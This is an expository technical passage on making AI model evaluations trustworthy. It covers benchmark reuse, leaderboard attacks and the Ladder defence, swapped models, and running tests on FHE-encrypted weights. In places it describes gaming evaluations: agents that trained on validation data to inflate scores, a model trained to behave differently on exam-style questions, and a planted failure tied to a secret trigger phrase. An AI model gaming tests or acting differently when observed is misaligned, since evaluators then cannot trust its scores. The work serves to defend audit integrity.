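A test that the evaluator has published is of little use for later models. In the protocol of Luck and colleagues, the developer receives the questions in the second step, so they are good for only one audit. To deal with this, Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors keep gathering fresh data, hide the questions during the audit with secure multi-party computation, or audit continuously on real users' data.

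Testing a model through the developer's ordinary online service also reveals the questions to the developer. With encrypted weights or a secure enclave, the evaluator could keep the questions private and reuse them to test another model.

Good test questions are expensive, so evaluators have reason to reuse them. An evaluator with 10,000 questions could use them all in one test with a margin of 1.6 points, or divide them into ten tests of 1,000 questions with a margin of 5 points each. The probability of an error larger than the margin is 0.013 for each test in either case. Reusing all 10,000 questions for every model would allow many tests with the smaller margin, but a developer could then tune its next model to the scores.

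Blum and Hardt showed that a simple attack can inflate the score on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept is only slightly better than chance, but the small advantages add up. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined list would score about 71%, though the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The inflation can grow with the square root of *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions.

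A remedy called the Ladder limits what the evaluator reveals. The evaluator compares each new model's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set step, such as 1 point, the evaluator rounds and publishes it. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best score. A developer that submits random lists of answers therefore learns almost nothing from most of them.

The proof uses the formula for *k* models fixed in advance. With steps of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, which limits the number of possible score histories. Each history leads a given developer to one next model. Blum and Hardt count all the models that could arise from these histories and apply the formula to that number, which is far smaller than the number of all possible models. The error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so it grows very slowly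 with the number of submissions.

They also tried the Ladder in practice. On a test with 4,000 hidden answers, their attack produced only a small bias under the Ladder, while the ordinary scoring used by Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, quickly became less accurate as submissions increased. When they used the Ladder to recompute the ranking of a real Kaggle contest from 1,785 submissions, the result was almost the same as Kaggle's own. The restriction would therefore have had little effect on the honest contestants.

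Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version on AI agents that develop models by themselves. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw the full score when both were tested on fresh data. The table shows how much feedback reduces certainty on a test of 5,000 questions. The last row is from Bertran and colleagues, and the other two follow from Hoeffding's inequality.

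| How the developer chose its models | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One model, fixed before the test | 1.9 points |
| 50 models, all fixed before the test | 2.8 points |
| Up to 50 models in sequence, with one bit of feedback after each | 2.4 points for the first model, 4.7 points after seven improvements |

For a developer that has read the questions, no margin holds.

The Ladder becomes weaker when one developer has several accounts, because the developer can pool the feedback from all of them. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt proposed a more conservative version that protects each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so it does not depend on honest registration.

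A more common difficulty arises when a benchmark gives separate scores for several skills. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied rankings that let users decide how much each skill counts. A model that is no better overall may still be the best for someone who cares mainly about coding, so many more submissions set a record under some weighting of the skills, and each record reveals something about the test. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of skills, until it reaches the number needed to give every submission an accurate score.

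They tried this on stored results from four public benchmarks for language models. Their attack created thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models, and then combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record, the final router beat all the genuine models on the questions it had been tuned to, but not on held-back questions, in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the individual task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The final router never came first on the held-back questions.

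A minimum step, as in the Ladder, helped much more when the attacker saw only the overall score than when it saw task scores. On HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks, a step of half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4% with only the overall score, and from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores.

Ordinary reuse of a test seems to do less damage than these deliberate attacks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room for the quirks of one test. They had an agent summarise its method in 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the test.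 In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or did better.

The Kaggle evidence is only partly reassuring for AI developers. Kaggle decides its final rankings on separate data that it uses once, so contestants who fit their models to the public ranking only hurt themselves. A company that wants to rank high on a public leaderboard faces no such second test.

The Ladder mainly limits what a developer can learn from scores. It doesn't protect against leaked questions, since a developer who has them can get a perfect score on its first attempt. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents often trained on the data. In 38 of 102 cases, the score on those data was more than 10% better than on fresh data. Testing an already fixed model on new questions protects against both leaked questions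 and repeated feedback, but each test uses up questions.

An evaluator could combine the two methods by running encrypted models on a hidden test and releasing the scores through a Ladder. But in the basic protocol the developer decrypts the exact score, so the evaluator would have to compare the encrypted score with the previous best and send only the result of that comparison for decryption.

### A different model in everyday use

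A developer can submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta's model Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, puzzling users who found it worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the listed model matched the public one.

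Committing to the tested model doesn't by itself stop the company from serving customers a different one, but it gives customers a way to check. In the scheme that Luck and colleagues describe, the auditor can sign the commitment, and the company returns each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. If the company switches to another model, it can no longer supply valid proofs. The protection applies only to answers that come with a proof, and proving every answer takes a lot of computation for a large model.

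The hash of an encrypted model is less useful to customers, because the company's service runs on the readable weights, which customers cannot compare with the encrypted model. As an easier check, the evaluator could occasionally test the public service on new questions and compare the score with the certified one. This would expose a large drop in quality, unless the company recognised the evaluator's account and used the tested model to answer its questions.

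The certificate covers only the version that the evaluator tested. Many later changes are legitimate, such as correcting faults or adding abilities, but even a small round of further training produces a different model that needs a new test.

### A fresh test can still be a bad one

Hoeffding's inequality relates a model's test score to its expected score on questions from the same source. It doesn't show that those questions measure what the evaluator wants to know. For example, an evaluator may use exam questions to test whether a model gives good medical advice, because they are easy to mark. A high score then shows that the model is good at medical exams, but the evaluator needs other evidence that it gives patients good advice. Hardt (2025) notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmark results may not transfer to the real world for many reasons.

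Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content secret, including its questions and answers, and publishing its design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They point to the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its live questions are secret, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades, so outsiders can criticise the exam without seeing the next exam's questions. An evaluator could publish this kind of material before any developer commits to a model.

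Errors in the answer key distort the score no matter how many questions the test has. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a longer test makes that score more precise without correcting it.

Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, ten about each of 100 texts. A model that misunderstands a text may get all ten wrong, so the test may provide only 100 independent pieces of evidence. At an error probability of 0.013, the margin is almost 16 points for 100 independent questions, compared with 5 for 1,000. The evaluator should calculate the margin from the number of texts, or ask only one question about each.

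A model may also behave differently if test questions look different from ordinary requests. A developer could train it to be careful in response to a typical exam format. Committing to the weights beforehand doesn't remove this behaviour, because it is already in the committed weights. Testers can address this by drawing the test from real requests or by writing questions that the model can't distinguish from them.

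Finally, an average score is a poor measure of rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000 has a 90% chance of giving none in a random test of 1,000 questions. At a million requests a day, it would give about 100. A developer could also plant such a failure and tie it to a phrase that only the developer knows, which a random test would almost certainly not contain.

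## How can a neural network run on encrypted weights?

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the products. FHE supports both operations, so an evaluator can carry them out on weights it can't read. A network also contains a few other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and these need substitutes.

### Hiding a weight behind noise

Modern FHE schemes build on a problem known as learning with errors. The developer's secret key is a list of whole numbers, *s*. To encrypt a number *m*, the developer picks a random list *a* of the same length and calculates

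*b* = *a*·*s* + scale × *m* + noise (mod *q*)

Here *a*·*s* is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. "Mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. The noise is a small random number, and the ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Anyone with the key can subtract *a*·*s* from *b*, divide by the scale and round to the nearest whole number, which removes the noise.

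This toy example uses *q* = 64, a scale of 16 and the key (1, 0). The model is a single neuron with weights 1 and 2. If both inputs are 1, its output is the dot product 1×1 + 1×2 = 3.

1. For weight 1, the developer picks *a* = (5, 11) and noise 1. Since *a*·*s* = 5, *b* is 5 + 16 + 1 = 22. The ciphertext is ((5, 11), 22).
2. For weight 2, the developer picks *a* = (7, 3) and noise 1. Now *b* is 7 + 32 + 1 = 40, and the ciphertext is ((7, 3), 40).
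3. The evaluator adds the two ciphertexts entry by entry and gets ((12, 14), 62).
4. The developer decrypts: 62 − 12 = 50, and 50/16 = 3.125, which rounds to 3.

For an input other than 1, the evaluator multiplies the whole ciphertext by that input. Multiplying the ciphertext for weight 1 by 3 gives ((15, 33), 66), and 66 is 2 modulo 64. Decryption gives 2 − 15 = −13, which is 51 modulo 64, and 51/16 again rounds to 3, but the noise has grown from 1 to 3. Once it reaches 8, half the scale, rounding can give the wrong number. The toy version can also represent only four messages, 0 to 3, so real schemes use a far larger *q*.

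Without the noise, anyone who knew the contents of a few ciphertexts could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. The noise makes every equation slightly wrong. *Activate Me!* (Njungle and Kinsy, 2025) defines the problem as recovering a hidden list, here the key, from such noisy equations. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that this is infeasible for long lists. A key of two numbers is easy to guess, but *HE-MAN* uses 938 numbers in a setting meant to withstand about 2 to the power of 128 operations.

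### Multiplying two encrypted numbers

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than adding them. For the two weights above, *b* − *a*·*s* is 17 and 33, each weight times 16 plus noise of 1. The product is 17 × 33 = 561. Its scale is 16 × 16 = 256, and 561/256 is about 2.2, which rounds to the correct answer, 1 × 2 = 2. (The modulus has to be larger than 64 for this to fit.)

The evaluator doesn't know the key, so it can't calculate 17 or 33. But it can multiply out the two expressions and leave the key entries *s*₁ and *s*₂ as unknowns. The result is a sum of six terms: a plain number and multiples of *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₁², *s*₁*s*₂ and *s*₂². The product ciphertext therefore has six entries instead of three, and the next multiplication would add more. A step called relinearization brings the ciphertext back to three entries. The evaluator replaces the extra terms using encryptions of the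 squares and products of the key entries, which are included in the evaluation key.

A step called rescaling then divides everything by 16 to bring the scale from 256 back to 16. The product 561 becomes about 35, which is 2 × 16 plus noise of 3. Adding the same two ciphertexts gave noise of only 2. The gap widens with larger numbers, because multiplication multiplies each number's noise by the other number.

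Rescaling also divides the modulus, so a new ciphertext can be rescaled only a fixed number of times, called its levels. Each multiplication uses up one level. Kanpak and Unat (2026) have 13 usable levels in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, which isn't enough for even a small language model.

Bootstrapping, which Gentry introduced with his first FHE scheme, turns a used-up ciphertext into a new ciphertext of the same number, with room for more multiplications. Decryption is itself a computation, so the evaluator can perform it under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key that the developer supplies. The result stays encrypted, so the number never appears in readable form. Kanpak and Unat point out that bootstrapping relies on the extra assumption, known as circular security, that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself. A bootstrap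 takes roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication, so designers try to use as few as possible.

### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

With a key of 938 numbers, each encrypted weight would take up 939 numbers. To avoid this, schemes for large networks replace the lists with polynomials of degree below *N*, and set *X*^*N* equal to −1 so that products also stay below degree *N*. The formula for *b* stays almost the same, but *a*, *s*, the message and the noise are now polynomials with *N* coefficients each. One ciphertext consists of two such polynomials and can hold *N*/2 separate numbers in slots, or 32,768 numbers for the common choice of *N* = 65,536.

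An addition or multiplication acts on all slots at once, but it combines only numbers in the same slot position. To add up numbers in different slots, the evaluator needs a third operation, rotation. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni give the example of rotating an encryption of [1, 2, 3, 4] by one place to produce an encryption of [2, 3, 4, 1].

Suppose those four numbers are weights and the input is [2, 0, 1, 1]. The dot product takes three steps:

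- Multiply slot by slot: [2, 0, 3, 4].
- Rotate by two places and add: [2, 0, 3, 4] + [3, 4, 2, 0] = [5, 4, 5, 4].
- Rotate by one place and add: [5, 4, 5, 4] + [4, 5, 4, 5] = [9, 9, 9, 9].

Each rotation doubles the number of products in every sum, so 15 rotations are enough for 32,768 slots. However, a rotation changes the key needed to decrypt the ciphertext. The evaluator has to use a rotation key to switch the ciphertext back to the original key, which makes rotation one of the slowest basic operations.

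Much research therefore goes into arranging the numbers so that fewer rotations are needed. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) encrypts a user's text and keeps the weights readable. It puts each column of the activations, the intermediate numbers in the network, into its own ciphertext. Multiplying activations by weights then takes no rotations, because the evaluator multiplies each encrypted column by readable numbers and adds up the results. This method works poorly with encrypted weights, because the developer would have to fill a whole ciphertext with copies of each weight. A model with eight billion weights would need eight billion ciphertexts.

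The batching in their method does suit a test, because an evaluator has all its questions at hand and can process many at once. A text of 128 tokens needs only 128 slots per column, so 256 texts fit side by side in one ciphertext.

### CKKS and TFHE

CKKS is one of the two FHE schemes that dominate work on neural networks. It packs numbers into slots and treats the noise as a rounding error, so a decrypted 3 might come out as 2.9998. Networks usually tolerate such errors. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels but adds a little more error.

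TFHE normally puts one number into each ciphertext. Its strength is that bootstrapping can also look up the number in a table, and a table can represent any function. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a table containing 6, 7, 3 and 5. The evaluator writes the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and shifts them by the encrypted number, without learning how far they moved. If that number is 2, the third entry moves to the front, and the evaluator extracts it as an encryption of 3.

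| | CKKS | TFHE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one ciphertext | Thousands | One |
| Result | Approximate | Exact for small whole numbers |
| Multiplying two ciphertexts | Built in | Needs a workaround |
| Other functions | Polynomials | Table lookups |
| Main weakness | Comparisons, and division over a wide range | Large amounts of data, high precision |

The third row matters most for encrypted weights. TFHE can multiply a ciphertext by a readable number, which is enough when the weights are readable. When both factors are encrypted, the evaluator can use the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4 and look up the two squares in a table. But that takes two bootstraps per product, and a large network has billions of products. CKKS is therefore the natural choice for the layers that multiply by weights, and TFHE is useful at most for the functions between those layers. The evaluator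 can convert ciphertexts between the two schemes because both are based on learning with errors.

### One input on its way through the network

Most published systems encrypt the user's data and leave the model unencrypted. *nGraph-HE* (2018) mentions the reverse arrangement for proprietary models, and Intoci, Sav and colleagues built it in *slytHErin* (2023). In their system, a model's owner sends the encrypted model to a client, who runs it on unencrypted data. The test works the same way, with an evaluator as the client.

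Consider a network that recognises handwritten digits in two layers. The evaluator begins with a readable image, a list of pixel values, and multiplies it by the first encrypted weight matrix. Intoci and colleagues store such a matrix by its diagonals. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the developer encrypts the diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). For the input (5, 6), the evaluator calculates

(1, 4) × (5, 6) + (2, 3) × (6, 5) = (5, 24) + (12, 15) = (17, 39)

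where × means multiplication slot by slot. This is the correct product of the matrix and the input. The second term uses the input rotated by one place. In the first layer that rotation costs nothing, since the evaluator can reorder readable pixels as it likes. Relinearization isn't necessary either, because one factor of each product is readable.

The first layer's output is encrypted. The evaluator applies a substitute for the activation function, the operation between layers that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships. It then multiplies the encrypted result by the second encrypted matrix. It must now rotate ciphertexts and relinearize every product of two ciphertexts. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplication and these follow-up steps often account for most of the computational work. The last layer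 produces ten encrypted scores, one for each digit.

Even so, Intoci and colleagues found that encrypting the model instead of the data made a 50-layer network with about a million weights less than 10% slower, far less than the tenfold slowdown mentioned earlier for encrypting both. The difference was probably small because encrypting either one requires the same activation functions and bootstraps, which take up much of the time in a deep, narrow network. Large language models have much wider layers, so the slowdown may be greater for them.

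Language models use a design called the transformer, in which activations become encrypted even earlier. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The evaluator knows which tokens are in the question, so it can pick out the right embeddings without any computation. But the embeddings are also weights, so they are encrypted, and all the arithmetic that follows involves encrypted activations.

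Each transformer layer first multiplies the activations by three weight matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys and uses the softmax function to turn the results into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the values, weighted by these shares. A feed-forward block multiplies the result by further weight matrices, with an activation function in between. The table compares the usual arrangement with the one for a test.

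| Step | Text encrypted, weights readable | Weights encrypted, question readable |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up embeddings | User does it before encrypting | Evaluator selects encrypted embeddings |
| Queries, keys and values | Readable × encrypted | Encrypted × encrypted |
| Comparing queries with keys | Encrypted × encrypted | Encrypted × encrypted |
| Averaging the values | Encrypted × encrypted | Encrypted × encrypted |
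| Feed-forward block | Readable × encrypted | Encrypted × encrypted |

Only the steps that use the model's large weight matrices change. *Felid* (2026), a design for adapting transformers to encrypted data, includes an algorithm for these matrix products. The evaluator multiplies packed activations by packed weights, rotates and adds the results to form the sums, and multiplies by a mask of ones and zeros to keep only the slots with finished sums.

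### Replacing functions that encryption can't handle

The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. CKKS can't do this directly, because the evaluator can't see which numbers are negative. It has to use a polynomial with a similar shape. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best polynomial of degree 2 is

*p*(*x*) = *x*²/2 + *x*/2 + 1/16

which is never off by more than 1/16. Outside that range it fails badly. ReLU turns −10 into 0, but *p*(−10) is about 45. A higher degree gives a closer fit or a wider range, and uses up more levels.

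The developer therefore has to estimate in advance how large the activations will get. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran sample texts through Meta's model Llama-3-8B, recorded the extremes in each layer and widened the range by a factor of 1.2. A second collection of texts gave similar values overall, though some layers deviated. An unusual question in a hidden test could push an activation out of range and turn the rest of the calculation into nonsense. The evaluator wouldn't notice because everything is encrypted, and the developer would lose points that its model deserved. A wider safety margin helps, but the developer must choose it before seeing the test.

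Polynomials also replace GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU used in many language models. Kanpak and Unat use a polynomial of degree 47 for GELU. Normalization keeps activations at a steady size by dividing them by a measure of their spread, so it needs a polynomial that approximates one divided by a square root.

Softmax is harder because it combines exponentials with a division. Fan and colleagues use a known shortcut. They shrink the inputs until the exponentials are easy to approximate, calculate each exponential's share of the total, and then repeatedly square the shares and divide them by their new total. Each round has the same effect as doubling the inputs. For example, the inputs 0 and 1 give shares of 0.269 and 0.731. The squares are 0.072 and 0.534, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.119 and 0.881, the shares for inputs of 0 and 2. Most layers of Llama-3-8B needed two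 rounds, and one needed five.

A table lookup in TFHE avoids polynomials but is imprecise when the input range is wide. Yu and colleagues show this with a four-entry table for 1/*x* between 0.1 and 2. The first entry returns 2.96 for every input from 0.1 to 0.575, while the true value falls from 10 to 1.7. Real tables have around 2,000 entries but cover much wider ranges. Yu and colleagues split the range into unequal segments, with more entries where the function is steep. In softmax, they compute the many exponentials in CKKS and use TFHE only for the single division.

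The accuracy lost in this way varies widely:

| Work | Network | Substitute | Loss compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intoci and colleagues | Digit recognition, 20 layers | Polynomials | About 0.13% |
| Intoci and colleagues | Digit recognition, 50 layers | Polynomials | About 2% |
| Njungle and Kinsy | ResNet-20, small photographs | Low-degree polynomials | 8.4 points |
| Njungle and Kinsy | ResNet-20, small photographs | TFHE finds the sign for ReLU | 2.4 points |
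| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Polynomials fitted to each layer | Perplexity 0.9% higher |
| Yu and colleagues | Language models | Polynomials and segmented tables | Perplexity 1.4% higher |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, an earlier system that used a single table for every function raised perplexity by 116%.

The loss of 8.4 points is due more to the use of polynomials that take little compute than to encryption. Njungle and Kinsy cite earlier systems that reached 91 to 92% on the same photographs with better polynomials, against 83.8% for theirs. They also tested only 250 images, so their figures could be off by several points. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity on about 1,000 tokens, using the polynomials but no encryption, so their figure leaves out the noise that CKKS adds. In a separate check, three encrypted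 runs all produced the expected next token.

Fan and colleagues also found that a model doesn't need equal precision everywhere. When they allowed larger errors in the less sensitive functions, the average degree of the SiLU polynomials fell from 64 to 23, and perplexity stayed at 12.79, compared with 12.67 for the original model.

Some researchers change the network to avoid functions that are difficult to compute under encryption. The simplest replacement for ReLU is the square, *x*², which takes a single multiplication. Njungle and Kinsy measured 99.4% accuracy on digits with it in the five-layer network LeNet-5, but they couldn't train ResNet-20 with it because the values used to adjust the weights grew uncontrollably. Other systems replace softmax in a finished language model with a simpler function, then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. A test would then measure the retrained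 model rather than the one customers use, so substitutes that closely imitate the original functions are safer.

### Scoring answers that nobody can see

Suppose a question has four options and the model produces an encrypted score for each. The evaluator needs to check whether the right option has the highest score, but can't read the scores. It turns them into an encrypted list with a 1 for the model's choice and a 0 for each other option. If the correct option is C, it multiplies this list, entry by entry, by the unencrypted list [0, 0, 1, 0] and adds up the entries. The sum is an encrypted 1 if the model chose C and an encrypted 0 otherwise. Adding these results over all the questions gives the encrypted total.

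The difficult part is finding the highest score. Older methods compare the scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and each comparison needs a deep polynomial. Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, do without comparisons. Their method, CutMax, repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the average from every score, divide by a multiple of the standard deviation, and add 1. Scores above the average are now above 1, and the rest are below 1.
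2. Raise every result to a high odd power, such as 11. Numbers above 1 grow, and positive numbers below 1 shrink towards zero.

With the scores 2, 1, 4 and 1 and a divisor of five times the standard deviation, the first step gives 1, 0.84, 1.33 and 0.84. The second step turns these into about 1, 0.14, 22.4 and 0.14, so the third option has 95% of the total after one round. Three or four rounds are enough for the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while a knockout tournament would need 16.

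Recording 0.95 instead of 1 for correct answers could lower a test score by dozens of points over 1,000 questions. To reduce this error, the evaluator can apply the polynomial 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and moves nearby values closer to them. Applying it once turns 0.95 into 0.993, and applying it again gives 0.9998. If two options have almost equal scores, the result may still be far from both 0 and 1, but such near-ties should be rare.

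The evaluator could also skip the search for the highest score and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct options. This needs only the softmax function and a multiplication by the answer key. The result is not the same measure as accuracy, so both sides would have to agree on it before the test.

Accuracy is easy to calculate because everyone knows the number of questions and can divide the decrypted total by it. Other measures involve dividing one encrypted number by another. Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024), in *FHAUC*, faced this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Several hospitals, for example, calculate predictions on their own readable data, encrypt their counts and send them to a server. The server adds the counts and works out the numerator and denominator under encryption. It doesn't divide them.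 Instead, it picks two random numbers *c* and *d* and returns encryptions of

numerator × *d* + denominator × *c*  and  denominator × *d*

together with the readable ratio *c*/*d*. The hospitals decrypt both values, divide the first by the second and subtract *c*/*d*, which leaves the AUC. The random numbers hide the original numerator and denominator. In the encrypted-weights test, the predictions would be encrypted as well, so the evaluator would first have to produce the counts with methods like CutMax.

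The evaluator can add a secret random number to a score before the developer decrypts it, then subtract that number afterwards. Intoci and colleagues use a similar mask, so the model's owner decrypts a result without learning it.

These methods work for questions with a fixed answer. People can't grade essays this way because the essays are encrypted and they can't read them. A second AI model could grade them, but it would have to run under encryption too.

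### Why generating text is harder than choosing an answer

A model can classify an image or answer a multiple-choice question in one pass through its layers. Writing an answer takes one pass per token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Feeding a token back in takes almost no effort without encryption, but it is harder with encryption because the evaluator doesn't know which token the model chose.

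Kanpak and Unat built a system that runs this whole loop on encrypted text, with readable weights. In each pass, it does the following:

1. It runs the model and gets an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It uses CutMax to produce an encrypted list with a value near 1 for the winning token and near 0 for all others.
3. It multiplies this list by the entire table of embeddings and adds up the results. Only the winner's embedding remains.
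4. It writes this embedding into the encrypted text at the next free position.

With encrypted weights, the embedding table in step 3 is encrypted too, so this becomes another large product of ciphertexts. The text also grows with each pass, and every new token has to attend to all earlier ones. Kanpak and Unat store the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens so the system doesn't have to recalculate them.

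The evaluator can't see when an answer is finished. A language model normally ends its answer with a special token, but here that token is encrypted like any other, so the evaluator has to fix the length in advance and generate that many tokens for every question, even if the answer is a single word.

A small numerical error can also do more harm in generated text than in a multiple-choice test, where it changes at most one answer. One wrong token becomes part of the input and may change the rest of the text. Kanpak and Unat compared encrypted and ordinary runs of a very small language model on prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, generating two tokens each time. The first token differed at one of the 13 lengths. They used random weights, so a trained model may do better or worse. They also found that how closely an encrypted run's final activations match the original is a poor guide to whether it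 chooses the right token. One run matched almost perfectly and still chose the wrong token, while another chose the right one despite a much poorer match.

Many models draw each token at random, with better chances for the more probable ones. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) uses a simple form of this sampling, because the usual ways of excluding improbable tokens rely on many comparisons. Avitan and colleagues add a suitable random number to each token's score and use CutMax to choose the highest, which has the same effect as drawing a token by its probability. The random numbers can be unencrypted, and in a test the evaluator could generate them from a seed that both sides had fixed beforehand.

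An evaluator can avoid the loop by appending each possible answer to the question. The model then only has to calculate each answer's probability, which takes one pass per answer. Alternatively, the developer could decrypt each token as it appears and send back its encrypted embedding, but the developer would see the model's answers and could probably guess the questions.

### What the evaluator can still see

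Encrypting the weights normally leaves the architecture visible, including the number of layers, the size of each weight matrix and the order of the operations. The evaluator also sees the polynomials that replace the activation functions, and the polynomials' ranges show roughly how large the activations get in each layer.

The sequence of operations has to be the same for every question, because the evaluator can't make decisions based on encrypted values. This particularly handicaps models that divide many of their weights among "experts" and use only a few for each token. The evaluator can't tell which experts the model has selected, so it has to run all of them and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero. A developer could use the same trick to disguise its model's size by adding parts that contribute nothing, but the evaluator would have to compute those too.

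## Does encrypting the weights bind the developer, and is the score honest?

Encryption hides the weights, but a ciphertext alone is not binding. Its content depends on the key, and only the developer knows the key.

### One ciphertext can hold two weights

In the toy scheme with a modulus of 64 and a scale of 16, one ciphertext can decrypt to different weights under different keys, and the ciphertext doesn't show which key is the true one. Under the key (1, 0), the ciphertext ((5, 11), 22) decrypts to the weight 1, because 22 − 5 = 17 and 17/16 rounds to 1. Suppose the developer later says that its key was (1, 1). Then *a*·*s* is 5 + 11 = 16, and the same ciphertext decrypts to 0, because 22 − 16 = 6 and 6/16 rounds to 0.

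A dishonest developer can prepare for this. The lists *a* should be random, but the developer picks them, and it can choose each one so that the file decrypts to model A under one key and to model B under another. After seeing the test, it names the key that gives the better score. With a key of 938 numbers, it could build in several hundred adjustments to the weights and decide the size of each one afterwards, which amounts to tuning the model on the test. The evaluation key makes this harder, because its relinearization and bootstrapping material works only with the secret key it was made for. But the developer makes the evaluation key too, so some further mechanism has to tie the encrypted weights and the evaluation key to one secret key.

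A public key can do that. It consists of encryptions of zero, which other people can use to encrypt their own messages. In the toy scheme, ((9, 20), 10) is an encryption of zero under the key (1, 0), with noise of 10 − 9 = 1. Under (1, 1), the noise would be 10 − 29 = −19. If the rules limit noise in the public key to an absolute value of at most 1, the developer can no longer claim that its key was (1, 1). In CKKS, the public key is a pair of very long polynomials, and there is a negligible chance that a second key with small entries also fits it.

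This works only if the *a* part of the public key is random. A developer that chooses *a* freely can construct a public key that fits two secret keys. The two sides can prevent this by deriving *a* from the hash of an agreed text. The developer should also give a zero-knowledge proof that it made the evaluation key from the same secret key.

Once the secret key is fixed, every ciphertext decrypts to one value, apart from the small rounding error in CKKS. But the ciphertexts must be well formed, with little noise and weights in the expected range. In the toy scheme, a ciphertext with noise of 7 still decrypts correctly, but adding two of them gives noise of 14 and a wrong answer. A developer could deliver such ciphertexts on purpose, blame a technical fault when the test produces nonsense, and ask for another attempt with a new model. The developer could be asked to prove that each ciphertext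 is well formed, but a model with eight billion weights fills about 244,000 CKKS ciphertexts. A simpler remedy is a rule that a failed run counts as the developer's one entry.

Even a perfectly binding ciphertext doesn't show when it was made. The developer can train a new model after the test, encrypt it under the same key and claim that this was the file it delivered in March. The evaluator would know the claim was false, but a customer would have to choose whom to believe, and the developer and evaluator might be working together. Publishing a hash of the ciphertext, the public key and the evaluation key before the test solves this, because a ciphertext made later would not match the hash.

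### Anyone can change an encrypted weight

Adding 16 to the last number of ((5, 11), 22) gives ((5, 11), 38), which decrypts to 38 − 5 = 33, and 33/16 rounds to 2. This changes the weight from 1 to 2, and whoever does it needs neither the key nor the old value. Cryptographers call this property malleability, and FHE depends on it, although most encryption is designed to prevent it.

Once the test is public, anyone who has both the encrypted weights and the evaluation key could in principle train the model on it without learning the weights. A training step consists of additions, multiplications and functions that polynomials can approximate, so it can run under encryption. The result would be a valid encryption, under the developer's own key, of a model fitted to the test.

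The dated hash exposes a substitution, because the altered file has a different hash. Encrypting the weights adds nothing to this protection.

A different hash doesn't prove that the weights have changed, however. Adding the encryption of zero ((9, 20), 10) to ((5, 11), 22) gives ((14, 31), 32), which decrypts to 18/16 and still rounds to the original weight, 1. If the developer has to replace its file for a legitimate reason, such as new software, it needs a zero-knowledge proof that the old and new ciphertexts encrypt the same numbers.

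Hashing the unencrypted weights together with a random number commits the developer to a model just as well as FHE does, and takes minutes even for a very large file. FHE also lets other people run the model while it stays secret. With only a hash, the developer has to run the test itself, so it sees the questions and has to prove that it reported the answers correctly.

The random number stops people from working out what was hashed by guessing. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of an unreleased paper's title, so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. Nobody could guess a private model's weights this way, but a freely available model would be easy to recognise. A hash of encrypted weights is safe from such guesses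 because encryption already mixes in random numbers.

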